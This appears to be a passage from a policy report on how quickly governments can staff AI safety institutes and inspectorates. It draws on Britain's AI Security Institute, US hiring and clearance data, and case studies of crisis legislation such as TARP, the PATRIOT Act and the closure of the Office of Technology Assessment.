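The midterms were the only one of the five whose date was known years ahead. Their likely direction was foreseeable too, since the president's party usually loses House seats at midterms. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the publication Transformer, judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the result had made strong AI legislation much more likely. The window's timing is more certain than what it will allow, because President Trump could still veto the bills that Democrats plan for 2027.

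A known date also helps opponents. Supporters of the EU AI Act could treat August 2026 as the start of enforcement for its high-risk rules, but companies that wanted looser rules could treat it as the deadline for politicians to decide whether the EU was ready. The politicians chose to postpone enforcement of those rules.

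## How long it takes to put experts in post

A forecast of a policy window is useful only if it leaves time to hire and prepare people. Putting an AI specialist to work in government involves five stages: getting money and authority, recruitment, security clearance, training, and learning how government works. Some of these can overlap. A recruit can study testing methods during the background check, but can't start a job that has no budget.

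Getting money and legal authority can be the slowest stage. US agencies begin preparing a budget about 18 months before the financial year it covers, and they generally can't start new programmes when Congress passes only stopgap funding. Creating a new agency also takes a law. A government can avoid much of this delay by putting new staff in an existing department and giving them no legal powers, as Britain did in 2023.

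### Hiring in the US federal government

The average time to hire a federal employee is 87 days, according to *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* by Starr, chief information officer of the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM). OPM's target is 80 days. The average was 101 days in the 2024 financial year, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

The average in OPM's *Time-to-Hire data* measures the time from when an agency confirms that a manager needs to hire to the recruit's first day, so it omits the time spent securing a budget beforehand and training the recruit afterward. It also covers every kind of job, from nurse to park ranger, and excludes failed searches, such as when an agency advertises for an AI tester, finds nobody and gives up.

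The average also doesn't measure whether agencies hired the right people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) reports that in 90 per cent of open competitions, agencies relied solely on a résumé review by personnel staff and a questionnaire in which applicants assessed themselves. Neither is a good way to find out whether someone can design a test for an AI model. In the 2023 financial year, 33,802 civil servants quit the federal government after less than a year.

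### Security clearances

Many AI jobs don't require a clearance, but someone who tests whether a model could help build a biological weapon may need to read classified material. The US government publishes several averages for clearance times, and they differ widely. The investigation times in the table come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, the official account of federal vetting, and the government-wide totals come from Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*. The figures for defence contractors come from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site.

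| What the average covers | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Background investigation only, April to June 2026 | 40 days | 60 days |
| Whole process, all of government, October to December 2025 | 92 days | 205 days |
| Whole process, defence contractors, 2026 | 197 days | 243 days |

The investigation times leave out the paperwork beforehand and the decision afterwards. For a contractor seeking Top Secret clearance, the decision takes 126 days, longer than the investigation. The investigation times also leave out the slowest tenth of cases, which probably include many people with foreign relatives or careers abroad, a group that includes many AI researchers.

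The government-wide totals combine civil servants, contractors and the armed forces. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains that they differ greatly from the averages for contractors because they include very many new military recruits. An 18-year-old recruit usually has less history to investigate than a mid-career researcher, so an agency that wants to hire a researcher from a technology company should plan for a longer wait than the government-wide figure.

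All these figures may be wrong by a fair amount. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found significant problems with the reliability of the data. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, the auditors judged 86 per cent of agencies' timeliness data inaccurate, and a third of it was off by more than 20 per cent.

However, the Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 per cent of workers can start after a preliminary check, before the final decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data in the previous quarter. People who already have a clearance can move much faster. The Department of War takes up to two days to accept a clearance granted elsewhere. The proposed reserve corps would therefore clear its members before a crisis.

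The Federation of American Scientists divides the earlier average of 101 days into 55 days for a candidate to accept an offer and 46 more for the recruit to start. Suppose an agency matches those times, a Top Secret clearance takes 205 days from the offer, and training takes 180. If the recruit must wait for the clearance to start, the total is 55 + 205 + 180 = 440 days. If the recruit can train on a preliminary approval, the clearance comes through during training, and the total falls to 55 + 46 + 180 = 281 days.

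### Where specialists learn the work

These figures assume that a suitable candidate already exists. A doctorate in computer science takes five or six years in the United States and three or four in Britain. North American universities award roughly 2,000 computing doctorates a year, many of them in fields other than AI. According to Stanford University's AI Index, under 1 per cent of new AI doctoral graduates went into government in 2021. The government could therefore recruit many more of them without waiting for universities to train more, if it could persuade them to come.

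Law and policy graduates are much more plentiful. US law schools alone produce more than 30,000 graduates a year. An American law degree takes three years after a first degree, and a master's in public policy takes two, or usually one in Britain. Few law graduates can judge a developer's safety tests, but an AI office also needs people who can draft orders that hold up on appeal.

Fellowships help people with one kind of expertise acquire some of the other. The Horizon Fellowship places people who know about AI or biotechnology in US agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. TechCongress places technologists with members and committees of Congress for about a year. GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance, runs three-month research fellowships in summer and winter. Cohort sizes vary, but are roughly 20 people for Horizon, a dozen for TechCongress and 10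 to 20 for GovAI.

The three programmes therefore train perhaps 60 people a year in total, and some of them go to companies or think tanks instead of government. More funding could expand the programmes within a year or two. But the fellowships are short because they select people who have already spent years studying or working in a relevant field, so a government that opened new fellowships after an AI accident would mostly be teaching existing specialists how policy works.

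### From taskforce to institute in Britain

Britain provides the best evidence of how quickly a government can assemble a technical AI team. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's launch, the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. The science department that housed the team had about 1,500 civil servants, but only one, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a researcher in frontier AI (the most advanced systems). He had paused a doctorate to join in April.

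The team measured its progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. After 11 weeks, the total was more than 50 years, according to its September report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). By its next report, seven weeks later, the total was 150 years (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The team had taken the name Frontier AI Taskforce on the day of the September report. In November, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, it became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

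| Date | Technical researchers | Combined experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years |
| September 2023 | – | Over 50 years |
| October 2023 | – | 150 years |
| January to February 2024 | 23 | 168 years |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | – |
| Mid-2026 | Over 100 technical staff | – |

The first recruits came from companies such as DeepMind and Microsoft and from research groups such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Others came from universities, and Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept a post at Oxford. Jade Leung, who had finished an Oxford doctorate on AI governance in 2019, joined from OpenAI in October 2023. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) announced the appointment of Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind.

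The taskforce admitted that it couldn't compete with companies on pay and tried to compete on mission instead. Technical staff can now earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000). A job advert reproduced by IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* breaks this down into a base salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" for scarce skills of £76,230, more than half the total. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of the staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

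The institute also needed a faster way to hire. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that sought-after AI researchers normally expect to start work within a week of applying. From 2024, the commission let the institute appoint some specialists for fixed periods without the usual open competition, as long as it followed set conditions, including technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitored how the institute used this freedom, then extended it.

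Hogarth joked that he was still learning to speak "civil service". The taskforce dealt with this partly by appointing a director, Ollie Ilott, who had led the prime minister's domestic private office, so the technical staff didn't all have to learn how to get a decision out of Whitehall before starting work.

The AI Security Institute (2025) dates its first evaluations of frontier systems to November 2023, five months after Hogarth's arrival and a year after ChatGPT's launch. By February 2024, it had begun to test models before their release. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced the institute's first published results, from tests in April 2024 of models that were already public.

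The AI Security Institute now has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to its recruitment advert *Director AISI*. The New York Times gave a total of roughly 100, which may refer only to technical staff. The institute receives £66 million a year, and the government promised a further £120 million in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, which is less time than any government would have needed to recruit a team.

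### A team built quickly from people trained slowly

The British case therefore shows that a government can build a testing team while a policy window is open, but not that it can train the people in that time. In early 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers with 168 years of combined experience, or about seven years each. Even if all 23 had joined on the first day, they would have gained only about 15 of those years (23 × 8/12) during eight months at the taskforce and institute. They gained at least 150 years, roughly nine-tenths of the total, elsewhere.

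Much of it came from organisations the British government hadn't set up for this purpose. DeepMind had been hiring AI researchers in London since 2010, and philanthropists had paid for much of the early research on AI safety. A government can hire people trained by companies and charities, which weakens the case for training all its own specialists in advance. But a country without a large AI industry or strong universities may have nobody nearby to hire.

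The supply of experts is also limited. The team's experience tripled in the seven weeks before the Bletchley summit, but grew by only 12 per cent over the following three months, when David Krueger also returned to academia. The slowdown is consistent with the most easily persuaded people having joined first, although the team also spent part of this period consolidating. Other governments were soon looking for similar people. Ten other countries have set up comparable bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), and the EU AI Office was hiring too. Governments can't all repeat Britain's success by recruiting from the same small group, and each experienced safety researcher they hire from a company leaves that company with one fewer.

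Britain saved time by setting up its institute without legal powers, so the institute, like its American counterpart, needs companies' consent to test their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days, but a delay that long could prevent the institute from testing a model before its release. The government had built the team during a policy window but three years later still hadn't given it a legal right to access the models.

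Security rules also limit whom the institute can assign to some work. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but standard clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten, according to the AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. A researcher who has just moved to Britain can start on unclassified work, but the institute cannot shorten the residence requirement by spending more.

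### How long an inspector takes to qualify

An institute that advises ministers can put experienced researchers to work almost immediately. An inspectorate with powers over companies would probably take longer to staff, because its decisions have to hold up when a company's lawyers and engineers challenge them. Nuclear safety inspectors are a useful comparison because they also judge complex systems that few outsiders understand.

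At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a new inspector usually takes about two years to qualify. Trainees study the regulations, take classroom and simulator courses on the type of reactor they will inspect, and accompany qualified inspectors at working plants. A board of experienced staff then questions them. Trainees can do limited work under supervision before they qualify. Many arrive with an engineering degree or experience in the nuclear navy, so their total technical training takes much longer than two years.

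The invented inspectorate described earlier allowed 12 months for training. With two years instead, it would begin work in month 41, not month 29.

AI inspectors might qualify faster than nuclear inspectors because there is less to teach. Reactor designs stay in use for decades and nuclear inspectors have well-established procedures, whereas AI testers are still working out their methods. But AI inspectors would need to retrain more often as those methods change. A new inspectorate would also have no qualified inspectors for the first trainees to accompany, so it would have to borrow them from bodies such as the AI Security Institute or let the first group learn by making mistakes.

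Short appointments add to the difficulty. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of testing at the British institute on a 24-month temporary appointment. That length suits an expert who can contribute from the first week, but trainees hired by an inspectorate on the same terms would leave at about the time they became fully useful.

### Whether AI tools shorten any stage

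AI could speed up some of the paperwork in recruitment. OPM guidance encourages US agencies to use it throughout hiring, for instance to highlight the parts of a résumé relevant to the minimum qualifications. Starr argues that many agencies had held back because they wrongly assumed that any use of AI in hiring would count as "high-impact" and bring extra rules. But Starr doesn't estimate how many days the tools will save. The tools also can't shorten an applicant's notice period or make a well-paid researcher more willing to take a pay cut. Applicants can use AI too, so agencies may have to read more applications.

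Automation has already shifted some of the work in security vetting rather than eliminating it. The US government now continuously checks records on people with clearances, instead of reinvestigating them every few years. The checks turn up useful information, but someone has to look into it. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the number of such cases awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. This contributed to a growing backlog at the agency that also investigates new applicants.

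AI tutors and coding assistants may help a lawyer understand a model evaluation or an engineer learn an unfamiliar testing tool sooner. It is hard to say how much time they save, and an inspector would still need to watch experienced colleagues deal with a company that disputes their findings.

The larger effect may be on how many experts a government needs, because a small team with automated tools could do work that once required a larger one. When the British institute's testers tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. The institute has also found that leading models can carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company network much faster than a skilled human, who would usually need 20 hours.

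But AI companies have the same tools and can use them to produce new models faster, which gives the testers more to do. Someone also has to decide whether a test measured the right danger. Testers who use a company's model to help assess that company's products need enough expertise of their own to notice when its answers are wrong.

### Low and high estimates

The table below gives estimates in months. The low figures mostly follow Britain's experience in 2023, although the times for training and for learning how government works are judgements. The high figure for authority is the 40 months between when the European Commission proposed the AI Act and when the Act entered into force.

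Clearance and learning how government works can overlap with training, so the low total is 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 months. This matches the time from Britain's funding announcement to its first evaluations, which is expected because the estimates largely come from that case. If the government can hire existing specialists, the high total is 40 + 6 + 24 = 70 months, or nearly six years. If it has to start with new doctoral students while legislators work on the law, the high total is 72 + 6 + 24 = 102 months, or eight and a half years.

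| Stage | Low | High | Can money shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding and authority | 2, for a team in an existing department | 40, for a major new law | Hardly, because it depends on politicians |
| Specialist education | 0, if the government hires trained people | 72, for a US doctorate | No, but it can pay for more places or attract people already trained |
| Recruitment, up to the first day | 2 | 6 | Yes, through better pay and more recruiters |
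| Security clearance | Under 1, for somebody already cleared | 8, or 24 for a new arrival in Britain | Partly, through more investigators, but not where residence rules apply |
| Training for the job | 3, for an experienced tester | 24, for an inspector with legal powers | A little, through more instructors and better equipment |
| Learning how government works | 1, alongside experienced officials | 12 | A little, by hiring officials to work with the specialists |

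## Does preparation change what governments enact?

Months or years of preparation are worthwhile only if they change what a government does once a policy window opens. Sherman argues that the content of crisis legislation depends "almost entirely" on existing proposals, relationships and trusted people. Sherman's evidence is three American laws: the 2008 bank rescue, a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks and the PATRIOT Act of 2001. All three drew on earlier work, but their histories support a weaker claim, and prepared proposals failed in other crises.

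### The bank rescue of 2008

The Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) was the US government's $700 billion fund for rescuing banks. Sherman mixes up two documents in saying that its terms came largely from a three-page proposal the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis.

The older one was a memo of options. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018) recall in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked staff in February 2008 to explore possible measures with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Swagel, a Treasury official at the time, wrote the memo with a colleague, Neel Kashkari (Swagel 2009). It went through more than a dozen versions in March and April, around the time the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed. Its options were for the government to buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure them, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages. In April,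 according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, Paulson took Swagel and Kashkari to see Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman.

The three-page bill came five months later. Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, went bankrupt on 15 September. Paulson and Bernanke then joined a morning conference call to sketch out a rescue, as the Los Angeles Times' *Suddenly, those bailout buckets looked too small* reported, and warned congressional leaders that night. The Treasury sent Congress the bill on 20 September. A timeline in Swagel's account places the drafting after Lehman's failure, so the text was only days old, although the options had existed for months.

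The Treasury hadn't asked for the money in the spring because officials were sure Congress would refuse while the economy was still growing. Jester and colleagues explain that officials also feared a failed request might cause the collapse they wanted to prevent. The plan therefore never went through the public softening up that Kingdon described, and most members of Congress first saw it during a panic. On 29 September the House rejected a negotiated version by 228 votes to 205. Share prices fell almost 9 per cent that day, and the House passed a revised version on 3 October.

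The three-page proposal anchored the negotiation, since the final law kept the $700 billion and the basic power to buy assets. But a clause that barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions provoked a backlash, and Congress added a special inspector general and an oversight panel. Swagel later called the proposal's sparseness a communications mistake, so Sherman's advice to keep proposals short may carry some risk.

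The Treasury then changed its plan. Paulson had wanted to buy bad assets, but more than 20,000 mortgage securities were eligible, and advisers expected that even small test auctions would have to wait until December. Staff had also worked on a scheme to buy bank shares alongside private investors, but by October hardly any were willing. So they designed a scheme without private money, mostly in four days, and presented it to the nine largest banks on 13 October. The law allowed this because it let the Treasury buy "any other financial instrument" it considered necessary for financial stability.

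Signé describes the strongest proposals as thoroughly thought out, technically viable and easy to implement. In 2008, Congress accepted a proposal that was hard to implement, and the easier one, buying bank shares, probably couldn't have passed. Swagel thinks it would have won no Republican votes in the House because opponents would have portrayed it as nationalisation. The months of preparation were still useful, mainly because officials had already discussed a second option by the time the first proved too slow.

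### SolarWinds and the PATRIOT Act

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to develop a strategy against major cyberattacks, and four of the commissioners were members of Congress. The commission's March 2020 report made more than 80 recommendations, including a law that would require companies to report serious attacks. Nine months later, the public learned that hackers had broken into federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds. Congress passed the reporting law in March 2022.

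SolarWinds explains less than Sherman's sequence suggests, though the order of events is right. Congress gave final approval to about 25 of the recommendations on 11 December 2020, two days before the hack became public. They were part of the annual defence bill, a routine window in Howlett's sense. The reporting law took another 15 months. During that time, a ransomware attack shut down a major fuel pipeline, negotiators dropped the reporting rules from the next defence bill, and Russia invaded Ukraine. The proposal survived because its sponsors in Congress kept bringing it back, and it is hard to say which event finally got it passed.

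Sherman adds that the government implemented roughly 80 per cent of the recommendations over five years, though that figure appears to include some that were only close to completion. Having legislators on the commission may explain the result better than one hack does.

The PATRIOT Act fits Sherman's account better. The Justice Department had a draft ready eight days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and President Bush signed the law on 26 October. Parts of it were versions of proposals that had stalled before the attacks. In 2000 the Clinton administration had asked Congress to extend to the internet the rules for tracing telephone calls, and a House committee had approved a bill against foreign money laundering.

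Congress also rewrote parts of the department's draft. It set many of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. The draft would have allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely, but Congress gave it seven days to charge them or begin deporting them.

*The World Changed Today* (Birkland, 2004) reached a similar conclusion about policy change after the September 11 attacks. The change rested largely on pre-existing ideas, many of which became law, although Birkland found some innovation in cockpit security. This is better evidence than Sherman's examples because Birkland asked whether and how much policy had changed, instead of starting from a law that had passed.

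### Plans that didn't fit and bills that failed

Britain had prepared for years for a pandemic, but mainly for influenza, and the public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that it had prepared for the wrong one. The 2011 strategy assumed that the government could not stop a new virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick and keeping society running. It relied heavily on antiviral drugs that did little against a coronavirus, and it contained no discussion of a national lockdown. Ministers largely abandoned the strategy in March 2020.

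The same preparation also produced a draft influenza bill, which worked better than the strategy. Officials wrote it after a pandemic exercise in 2016, and in 2020 they adapted it into the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in six days. The bill was easier to adapt than the strategy because much of it made existing rules more flexible, for instance by letting retired doctors and nurses return to work quickly.

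A prepared bill can also fail because it lacks votes. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Supporters of gun control had the president's backing and could easily revive the text of the federal assault weapons ban that had been in force from 1994 to 2004. The following April the Senate rejected a new ban by 60 votes to 40, and a compromise on background checks got 54 of the 60 votes it needed. New York, where the governor could assemble a majority, had tightened its gun laws within five weeks of the shooting. The proposals were similar, so the difference in outcome was mostly political.

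The Treasury had also prepared a blueprint for reorganising financial regulation, which it published in March 2008 after inviting public comment the previous October. Some journalists mistook it for the Treasury's response to the financial crisis. Swagel recalls, however, that everyone knew September was the wrong time for such fundamental changes. The blueprint proposed closing one regulator that Congress did abolish in 2010, but it also proposed merging two others that Congress kept separate. Despite the public consultation, the blueprint therefore had less immediate influence than a memo that officials had mostly discussed in private.

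| Shock | Ready beforehand | Age at the time | Who carried it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September attacks, 2001 | Stalled proposals on internet tracing and money laundering | About a year | Justice Department and members of Congress | Versions of both became law in 45 days |
| Lehman's bankruptcy, 2008 | Memo with four options | 5 months | Paulson and Bernanke | Law in 18 days, then a change of remedy |
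| Sandy Hook shooting, 2012 | Expired federal ban on assault weapons | 18 years | Senator Dianne Feinstein | The Senate rejected it |
| SolarWinds hack, 2020 | Recommendation for a reporting law | 9 months | Members of Congress, some of them commissioners | Law in 15 months |
| COVID-19 in Britain, 2020 | Influenza strategy | 8 years | Health officials | Ministers largely abandoned it |
| COVID-19 in Britain, 2020 | Draft influenza bill | Up to 3 years | Health officials and ministers | Parliament passed an adapted version in 6 days |

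### Chatham House's three crises

In their Chatham House paper on AI crises, Wilkinson and colleagues chose cases partly because governments had responded differently. They included a failure, which makes their comparison more informative than a list of laws that passed.

They regard the international response to the 2008 financial crisis as a success. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed, and governments gave them more to do. Governments also turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, and agreed stricter rules on how much capital banks must hold.

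In May 2017, the WannaCry malware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and locked files at about a third of Britain's National Health Service trusts. Britain then centralised its response to cyber crises. Wilkinson and colleagues found that international governance changed little, and they attribute this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but governments again created few lasting international institutions or procedures. The World Health Organization (WHO) could not enforce its guidance, and governments blamed one another and competed for vaccines.

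Wilkinson and colleagues think the 2008 response succeeded because it met their conditions for cooperation, such as shared harm and capable existing institutions, and because a few bodies had the authority to act. These conditions are plausible, but three cases are too few to show which mattered most or whether all are necessary.

The 2008 crisis was also harder to predict than this account suggests. Wilkinson and colleagues say that people could diagnose it quickly because they understood how financial panic spreads. But Swagel recalls that nearly every Treasury action had consequences that officials did not foresee or foresaw only imperfectly. For instance, they did not expect Lehman's failure to start a run on money market funds, which savers had treated as almost as safe as bank accounts.

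The condition about institutions is hard to apply before a crisis. The WHO existed in 2020 and had procedures for declaring an emergency, yet Wilkinson and colleagues count it as too weak. Their judgement is fair, but if analysts can judge an institution's strength only from how it handles a crisis, they can't use that strength to predict the response. For AI, it would help to test beforehand whether the national safety institutes can exchange confidential findings within a day, rather than only count them.

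### How often shocks lead to change

Birkland's earlier research compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. An organised network of earthquake scientists and engineers used each new disaster to argue for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group, so congressional debate after them concentrated on relief. Prepared proposals clearly succeeded in the case of oil spills. Congress had argued about liability for spills since the mid-1970s, until the *Exxon Valdez* disaster of 1989 ended the deadlock and Congress passed a new law the following year.

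These comparisons suggest that organised experts affect what politicians discuss after a disaster, but they do not show how often disasters generally produce new laws. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) proposes a model in which governments learn by accumulating experience over several events. A government might therefore learn little from a single AI accident, even if the accident led to a law.

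Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, looked for a general pattern across 85 countries that had reported their progress under a United Nations agreement on reducing disaster risk. Each government scored itself from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and public education. The researchers checked whether average scores rose more between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 in countries where disasters had recently been more frequent or severe than usual for that country.

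Sixty-three countries reported improvement, but the relationship between disasters and improvement was very weak and slightly negative, whether disasters were measured by deaths, economic losses, the number of people affected or the number of events. Countries differed a great deal. Chile and Japan both suffered unusually severe disasters, but Chile's average score rose by 0.85 points while Japan's hardly changed.

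Governments graded themselves, however, and a broad score might miss one important law. Japan may have had less to add because it already had extensive disaster policies, although Nohrstedt and colleagues found that starting scores did not explain the overall result. They did not record which countries had proposals ready, so their data can't show whether preparation explains the difference between Chile and Japan. But the study is a good reason to doubt that a serious AI accident would lead to better policy by itself.

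### What the successes can prove

Studying only laws that passed makes preparation look more effective than it is. Suppose there are 100 shocks, and somebody has a proposal ready for 80 of them. Governments pass a law after 16 of those 80 shocks and after 4 of the other 20. A researcher who looked only at the 20 laws would find that 16 of them, or 80 per cent, had a ready proposal behind them, even though the chance of a law was 20 per cent with or without one. This problem arises in practice because somebody has already written a plan before almost every disaster.

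A fair test would compare shocks with and without ready proposals, and nobody seems to have done this on a large scale. The test would also have to consider what the laws contained, because a ready proposal could determine a law's contents even if it doesn't make a law more likely. That possibility is closer to Sherman's claim and to Birkland's finding about the 2001 attacks.

It is also hard to separate a proposal's effect from that of the people who hold it. The insiders behind Sherman's three laws had drafts, but writing laws on the subject was their job, so the drafts may not be why they succeeded. Paulson would have asked Congress for money in September 2008 even without the memo, though perhaps a few days later and knowing less about the alternatives.

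Outsiders had some influence on the bank rescue, but it depended on what officials were already considering. The economist Luigi Zingales proposed making banks' creditors exchange their debt for shares. Swagel considered this unrealistic because it required changing bankruptcy law, and Congress had debated the previous major change to that law for years. Academics who wanted the government to buy bank shares had more success. Swagel says their public support helped when the Treasury switched to that option, which it had been discussing since the spring. Other academics helped design the auctions for bad assets, which the Treasury set aside in October. An AI researcher outside government might similarly have more effect by strengthening an option officials already have than by proposing a new one.

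A prepared proposal that becomes law may still not work well. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act became the legal basis for a programme that collected Americans' telephone call records in bulk. In 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it had found no investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome.

The Department of Homeland Security had mixed results too. In early 2001, a commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, had proposed a homeland security agency with the federal disaster agency at its centre. After the attacks, Congress created a much larger department that absorbed the disaster agency. Research listed on the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* page found that the national focus on homeland security drew attention away from natural hazards and helped erode the government's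 capacity to manage disasters. Hurricane Katrina exposed this weakness in 2005. The commission's proposal may not be to blame, because Congress created a different department, but having a proposal ready did not prevent the mistake.

Birkland (2009) notes that attacks and disasters create political pressure to "do something", and questions whether policymakers drew the correct lessons from them. Ready proposals may make this problem worse. A politician who needs to act this week will prefer a finished bill to an investigation that might show the bill addresses the wrong cause. After an AI accident, it would be sensible for someone other than a bill's sponsors to check whether the bill would have prevented it.

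### Texts, people and legal powers

In some of these crises, a government had a text ready but not enough people to use it. Britain passed its Coronavirus Act quickly, but it had already stopped testing most people with symptoms on 12 March 2020 because it lacked the capacity. South Korea had changed its laws and hired more disease investigators after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. It approved its first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020 and could soon test and trace contacts on a large scale. The countries differed in many other ways, but an emergency law could not have given Britain laboratories and trained tracers within a few weeks.

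The WannaCry attack is a smaller example. Microsoft had released a fix for the software flaw two months earlier, but many organisations, including parts of the health service, had not installed it. Some hospitals shut down their own systems because they had not received central advice early enough. The response lacked staff to apply the fix and a working way to tell them what to do.

Capable people can make up for a poor text more easily. The Treasury's officials and lawyers replaced their unworkable plan in days, with help from regulators and outside experts. One of the main designers, Dan Jester, was a contractor, which gives some support to the idea of a reserve of AI experts. But the team also needed a law broad enough to permit the new plan. If Congress had allowed the Treasury to buy only mortgage assets, they would have had much less freedom to change the plan.

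Experienced staff can also slow a response. In July 2008 Congress gave a regulator new powers to take control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies. The administration had long wanted some of these powers, and the regulator used them within six weeks. But Swagel recalls that its examiners struggled to accept that companies they had supervised for years were failing. The Treasury had brought in a team from Morgan Stanley to examine the accounts. An AI institute that had repeatedly judged a model safe might have the same difficulty after an accident, which is a reason to arrange for outside reviewers as well as permanent staff.

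Where officials already had legal powers, they didn't have to wait for a policy window. The Federal Reserve rescued Bear Stearns under a lending power that Congress had created in 1932. Congress had widened the power in 1991 so that the Fed could lend to securities firms more easily in a crisis (Brookings 2018). A provision added after the 2001 attacks let the Fed approve the loan with only four votes. England's first COVID-19 lockdown relied mainly on a 1984 public health law that Parliament had updated in 2008, not on the new Coronavirus Act. In both cases, lawmakers had responded to one crisis with general powers that officials could use in a different one.

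General powers still have limits. The Fed could lend only if it expected full repayment, and it concluded that Lehman did not have enough security to offer. The Treasury had no explicit crisis powers in September 2008, so it used a fund that Congress had created to stabilise the dollar to back a guarantee of money market funds. The guarantee stopped the run on money market funds, but in October Congress barred the Treasury from using the dollar fund for such guarantees in future. In 2010 Congress also stopped the Fed from making emergency loans to rescue individual failing firms. If officials use an old power in an unexpected way during an AI crisis, legislators may likewise stop them from using it that way again.

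## Does capacity built early last?

The Federal Reserve could use a 1932 lending power in 2008 because a law stays in force, at no cost, until a legislature changes it. A team of experts needs more upkeep because skills go out of date, people leave, and politicians may stop supporting the institution that employs them. A government can retrain staff and replace those who resign as long as it keeps funding the work. A loss of political support is much harder to repair because the money and the permission to hire usually disappear with it.

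The United States has built several bodies of experts ahead of need, and their histories suggest which of these losses does the most damage.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because its members felt outmatched by the executive branch, which proposed most new technology programmes and supplied most of the experts who testified about them. The OTA was meant to tell Congress early about the likely benefits and harms of new technologies. It produced about 750 reports and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. By 1995 it had a budget of $21.3 million and could employ up to 143 people, plus contractors.

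Its designers tried to keep it out of party politics. Its board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and its reports set out options without recommending one. Critics still accused it of bias. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, alleged that part of the office had set out to discredit President Reagan's planned missile shield. Others complained that a report could take 18 months or more, by which time Congress might already have decided. The most common argument against it in 1995 was duplication. Representative Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee that handled its budget, said it had done a good job but other agencies could do the same work.

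*Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, which the Office of Technology Assessment wrote as it faced closure, pointed out that critics had raised concerns very similar to these before the office was founded. But the politics had changed. Republicans had just won the House for the first time in 40 years and wanted to shrink the government. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, they closed one of Congress's own offices mainly to gain the moral authority for deeper cuts elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times (1995) described the office as the first of several agencies they wanted to eliminate entirely, including the Commerce Department, which survived.

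The foundation credits a single OTA study, on the Social Security Administration's computers, with saving $368 million, about 17 times the office's annual budget. The office still closed, because its benefit was spread across all taxpayers and few people outside Congress would have noticed a month later that it was gone. Its small budget also made it easy to cut. Some House members proposed moving most of its money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service and cutting 50 of its 190 jobs, but the final law did not include the transfer.

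Congress never repealed the statute that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by voting money for it. The House tried in 2019 with $6 million, but the final budget included nothing. Congress's audit office, GAO, has gradually taken over some of the work. It published a pilot assessment in 2002 and had completed 16 assessments by 2019. That year it opened a dedicated office with 49 analysts and announced plans to expand to 140, almost exactly OTA's old staff limit. By staff size, Congress was still trying to recover the lost capacity 24 years after OTA closed, even though the statute had remained in force.

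### The Epidemic Intelligence Service

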